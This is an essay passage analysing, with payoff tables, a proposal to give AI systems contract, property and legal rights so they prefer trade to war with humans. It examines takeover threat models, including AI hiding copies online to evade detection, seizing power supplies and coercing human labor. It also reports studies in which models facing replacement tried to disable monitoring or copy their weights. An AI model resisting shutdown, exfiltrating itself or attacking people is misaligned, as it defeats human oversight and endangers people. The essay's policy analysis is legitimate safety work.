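Governments usually deter violence by threatening punishment, but this wouldn't deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down if they can, whether or not it attacks. If it attacks and loses, people will shut it down, as it expected them to do anyway, and if it wins, nobody will be able to punish it.

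### Protection from shutdown

People could instead promise not to shut the AI down. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that forbids people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but still lets them make it work for them. The game then becomes:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

The law transfers 1,500 from humans to an AI that doesn't fight. An exploited AI now does better by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000). Humans do better by exploiting an obedient AI (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000). Neither side gains by changing its choice, so the peace is stable. But it depends on exploitation, because if humans left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

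The arrangement is also fragile. The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AI will attack, and less than 2,000, or humans will stop exploiting. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the transfer would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible.

The AI also has reason to doubt the promise. More generous protection requires people to give up more, so they would gain more by withdrawing it later. They might be especially tempted if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

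### Harming something that can be copied

This analysis assumes that protection harms people about as much as it benefits the AI. Whether that's true depends on what the AI counts as a loss. People can save a copy of a program before they shut it down, and other copies may be running elsewhere. An AI might also care about its goal without caring about its own survival, or the other way round.

| What people do | AI that wants its goal achieved | AI that wants to survive |
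|---|---|---|
| Delete one of many identical copies | Loses little | May lose nothing, if it counts the others as itself |
| Shut down every copy but keep a backup | Loses the time it is off | Loses little, if it expects a restart |
| Retrain every copy to pursue another goal | Loses almost everything | May lose nothing, if it counts the result as itself |
| Replace it with a better system that has the same goal | Gains | Loses everything |

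A threat or promise about the wrong kind of loss would therefore have little effect. Experiments haven't settled which kind matters to current systems. Salib and Goldstein cite studies in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some tried to disable their monitoring software or copy their weights (the numbers that define a trained model) to another server. They could have done this to protect their goals or to protect themselves.

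Copies that an AI hid around the internet would work somewhat like missile submarines, because they would be hard to find all at once. If people had a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would have about a 35 percent chance of finding all of ten copies and a 0.5 percent chance of finding all of fifty. Like a missile shield, the copies would give the AI less reason to fear both a surprise attack and retaliation.

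A backup of the AI that people hold could work better. If they promised to restart it after a peaceful shutdown and delete it after an attack, the backup would be a pledge that might be valuable to the AI but of little use to people. Storage is also cheap. Suppose that protection gives the AI two units of value for every unit people give up to provide it. In the version with 3,999, any protection for which people give up between 500 and 999 units would then satisfy both sides.

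Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has taken a small step in this direction. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. But it didn't promise to act on those preferences, and an AI with a goal to pursue gains little from existing as a stored file. The commitment may make retirement less threatening, but it doesn't depend on how a model behaves, so a model wouldn't lose its protection by attacking.

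### Giving the AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue people who wrongfully harm them. Their main reason is that trade, unlike protection, benefits both sides.

A sale can be a prisoner's dilemma, like Bill and Rose's swap, but an enforceable contract removes the temptation to cheat. In this table, the buyer's payoff comes first.

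| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the seller keeps it | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the buyer keeps it | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither keeps it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If humans and AIs signed a contract not to attack each other, no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing power. The AI would need property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate the computing power. It would also need the right to sue, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

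Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the relationship, and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, and the large game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | More than 5000 each |

Punishment can now work too, because the AI has something to lose. A court could fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business, with small penalties for small offenses. In most of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, the AI partner had no use for the money it lost, but an AI that needed to buy computing power would have a use for it.

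### How much trade is enough

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000.

How often the two sides trade therefore matters. If both value next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's, about 84 trades a year would be enough. If the relationship had a 50 percent chance of ending each year, they would need about 834. That many trades may not be hard to reach, since Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of agreements between people and AI systems.

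Their model also assumes that an attacker gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. In their smaller example, each of three rounds of trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10, so trading throughout earns 12, more than attacking. But if an attacker could keep what it had already earned, it could trade twice and attack in the third round, for a total of 18. An AI that had already used its computing power to reach some of its goals would keep that benefit whatever happened next. Peace would then depend on how much trade each side still expected, so a known last round would be dangerous, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma.

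Even with enough trade, both sides might attack, because the final game is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Each side does better by keeping the peace only if it is sure enough that the other will too. Just after the 1,667th trade, when peace is worth 5,001, it would have to be 99.9 percent sure. By Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition, peace survives a slight difference in judgment between the sides only if it is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 trades.

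Salib and Goldstein reply that long-term trade would be worth far more than an attack, and that rights would also show AI systems that people intended to cooperate. They favor granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and people could exploit them instead, because giving something up is more convincing than making a promise. They aren't worried about being stuck with a mistake, because people would probably agree to override the rights if an AI did something frightening. But an AI could foresee that people would abandon the rights in a panic, which makes the rights less reassuring.

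People might also pass a law to confiscate an AI's wealth. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreigners and foreign companies often have no vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their contracts and property become worthless, because that would end profitable trade. They also mention that trade didn't sufficiently protect Jewish merchants in Portugal. The Portuguese Inquisition seized their wealth, and lenders became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general, which hurt Portugal as a whole but not the inquisitors.

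### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something an AI wants. At first, people would have resources such as computers, but an AI could eventually buy those. After that, Salib and Goldstein write, trade would protect people only if human labor remained valuable.

Some researchers think people and AI systems could still gain from trade even if AI systems became better than people at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would need an hour and would charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

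An AI can copy itself, so it wouldn't run short of time as Alice does, but it might run short of computer chips. For example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to repair its servers if doing the repairs itself would use chips that could otherwise be finding primes. If it were short of energy instead, people would be competing with it for the resource it needed most. It might then do better to take over the power supply and let them starve.

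The AI might also force people to work instead of paying them. This is Barry's objection to theories of justice based on mutual advantage, with humans as the weaker party. Humans can exploit an AI in Salib and Goldstein's protection game, but an AI can't exploit humans in any of their games. If an AI gained more from forced labor than from paid labor, comparative advantage would give it a reason to keep people alive but not to treat them well.

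### When the AI grows stronger

An AI that could defeat humanity without losses or risk, and that needed nothing from people, would have no reason to trade. People would then be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures. Property rights could help an AI reach that point by letting it buy weapons, political influence or the means to improve itself. According to The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, Goldstein expects conflict to become rational for AI systems once they control enough resources, because their chance of winning would then outweigh the advantage people get from designing them to be easy to shut down.

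Salib and Goldstein respond that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so rights could at worst delay the war. They admit that a later war could be harder to win. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and require them to keep records of how they use computing power. They would also deny AI systems general rights to privacy and to reproduce.

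People could also make an attack less worthwhile for an AI, for example with an off-switch that works only some of the time. If a failed attack were worth nothing to the AI, a switch that worked 30 percent of the time would lower the expected value of attacking peaceful humans from 5,000 to 3,500. Another suggestion is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. Losing those chips might hurt the AI a great deal and people only moderately.

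The claim that rights could only delay a war depends on the original game being a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein note that it could instead be a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. But an AI that relied on people to run power plants and replace broken hardware might gain little by defeating them. If a successful attack were worth 2,500 to either side instead of 5,000, both would prefer peace even without new rights, provided each was at least two-thirds sure that the other would keep the peace. Slight doubts about each other's judgment would then make war likely but not inevitable. In that case, rights that made an AI much stronger could cause a war that might otherwise have been avoided.

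### Many AI systems and many people

The model also treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for copies of a single system, because copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one decision-maker. They add that the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others. Treating all humans as one player is a simplification, because a company can gain by shutting down an AI while others bear most of the risk.

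If AI systems had different goals, one might attack while others were trading peacefully. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests encouraging such differences to make a joint attack harder. Schelling observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. But AI systems that can't coordinate an attack may also be unable to make an agreement that binds them all. People attacked by one system might also not wait to find out which others were dangerous.

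Goldstein thinks AI systems could fight a war without a government. They could begin with something like a labor strike at a company, then pool money and form groups to protect each other. If people kept them in a condition like slavery, the result might resemble a civil war. An AI that had never considered leaving its owner might then have to choose a side.

### Why bargains would be harder

In Fearon's bargaining model, a settlement depends on the two sides roughly agreeing about who would win and trusting each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that these conditions are less likely to hold between humans and AI than between human states.

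It would be hard to estimate who would win a war between people and AI. No such war has ever happened, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning one. Biological weapons may be useless against software, and an AI might fight mainly over computer networks. AI systems also make decisions very quickly and can behave in surprising ways outside the conditions in which people tested them.

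Two sides that are uncertain who would win a war can still settle, since they might make the same estimate of their chances. Goldstein thinks disagreement is likely because people and AI systems may analyze evidence differently, each side has reason to bluff, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could win. Greater losses from war can make a settlement possible despite such disagreement, as they do between states. Even if people were certain of victory and the AI thought it had a 40 percent chance, the two sides could settle if war would destroy 30 percent of what they were dividing.

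A settlement might not last if the AI kept improving. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect continued improvement: developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help build better ones. In Powell's model, a large and rapid shift in power can lead the declining side to attack while it still can. Some compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, while being allowed to improve itself even a little would make it stronger. Finland faced a similar problem when Stalin demanded some of its islands, because giving them up would have weakened it.

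War would destroy trade between people and AI systems, so trade would make a larger shift in power safe. But this would stop working if people expected their labor to become worthless. AI systems would then soon have little to lose by fighting people, which would give people a reason to attack before then. Salib and Goldstein think mutually beneficial rights avoid the problem of power shifts, but this is true only if people expect the benefits to last.

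A war might also be harder to limit once it began. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. A side should therefore limit its own fighting only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will do the same.

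Human enemies can sometimes reach that level of confidence without talking, by settling on an obvious place to stop, which Schelling called a focal point. An army might halt at a shoreline, or both sides might refrain from using gas. Many of these limits rely on the two sides having similar things to lose. One government can spare another's cities in the hope that its own will be spared, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centers may stand inside human cities, where people couldn't attack them without endangering other people.

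Having little in common could also reduce conflict, because the two sides might want different things. Goldstein mentions that AI systems may not care much about controlling territory. If so, humans and AI systems would lack one common reason for war, as well as the usual ways of limiting it. But AI systems would still need chips and electricity, and they might fight over those.

Goldstein proposes creating some of the missing similarities. People could separate military AI systems from civilian ones, give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the city were attacked. These computers would serve as hostages only if the AI valued them, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not. Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems participate in democratic government, because democracies rarely fight each other. Salib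 and Goldstein are less sure about political rights, since a vote over public spending may only redistribute wealth without creating any.

### Slowing the power shift

Salib and Goldstein regard the AI systems of early 2026 as too weak to be players in their game, because people could still reliably control them. They also wrote that AI systems could only complete tasks that would take a person less than a day. But in April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By November, models were solving open mathematical problems, though that doesn't show how close an AI is to being able to win a war.

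To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. This could help because, in Powell's model, a gradual shift is easier to settle peacefully than a sudden one.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They are concerned with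 control in general, but a limit relative to human ability would also address the balance of power between humans and AI.

The companies would need a way to measure a model's capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the later stages of its training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results as a "loss", the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76.

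Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, pointing out that each company measures this loss on its own private code, so the results aren't comparable. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays don't mention outside verification, while Kaplan's post suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without some outside verification, each company would have to trust that its rivals had stopped when they said so. A company that feared being overtaken might have the same reason to break the agreement as a player in a prisoner's dilemma has to defect.

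Kaplan also warned that a limit on this score could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and he thought this might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but because of later training they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of capability. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated the two models as equals, so it could miss the kind of power shift it was meant to prevent.
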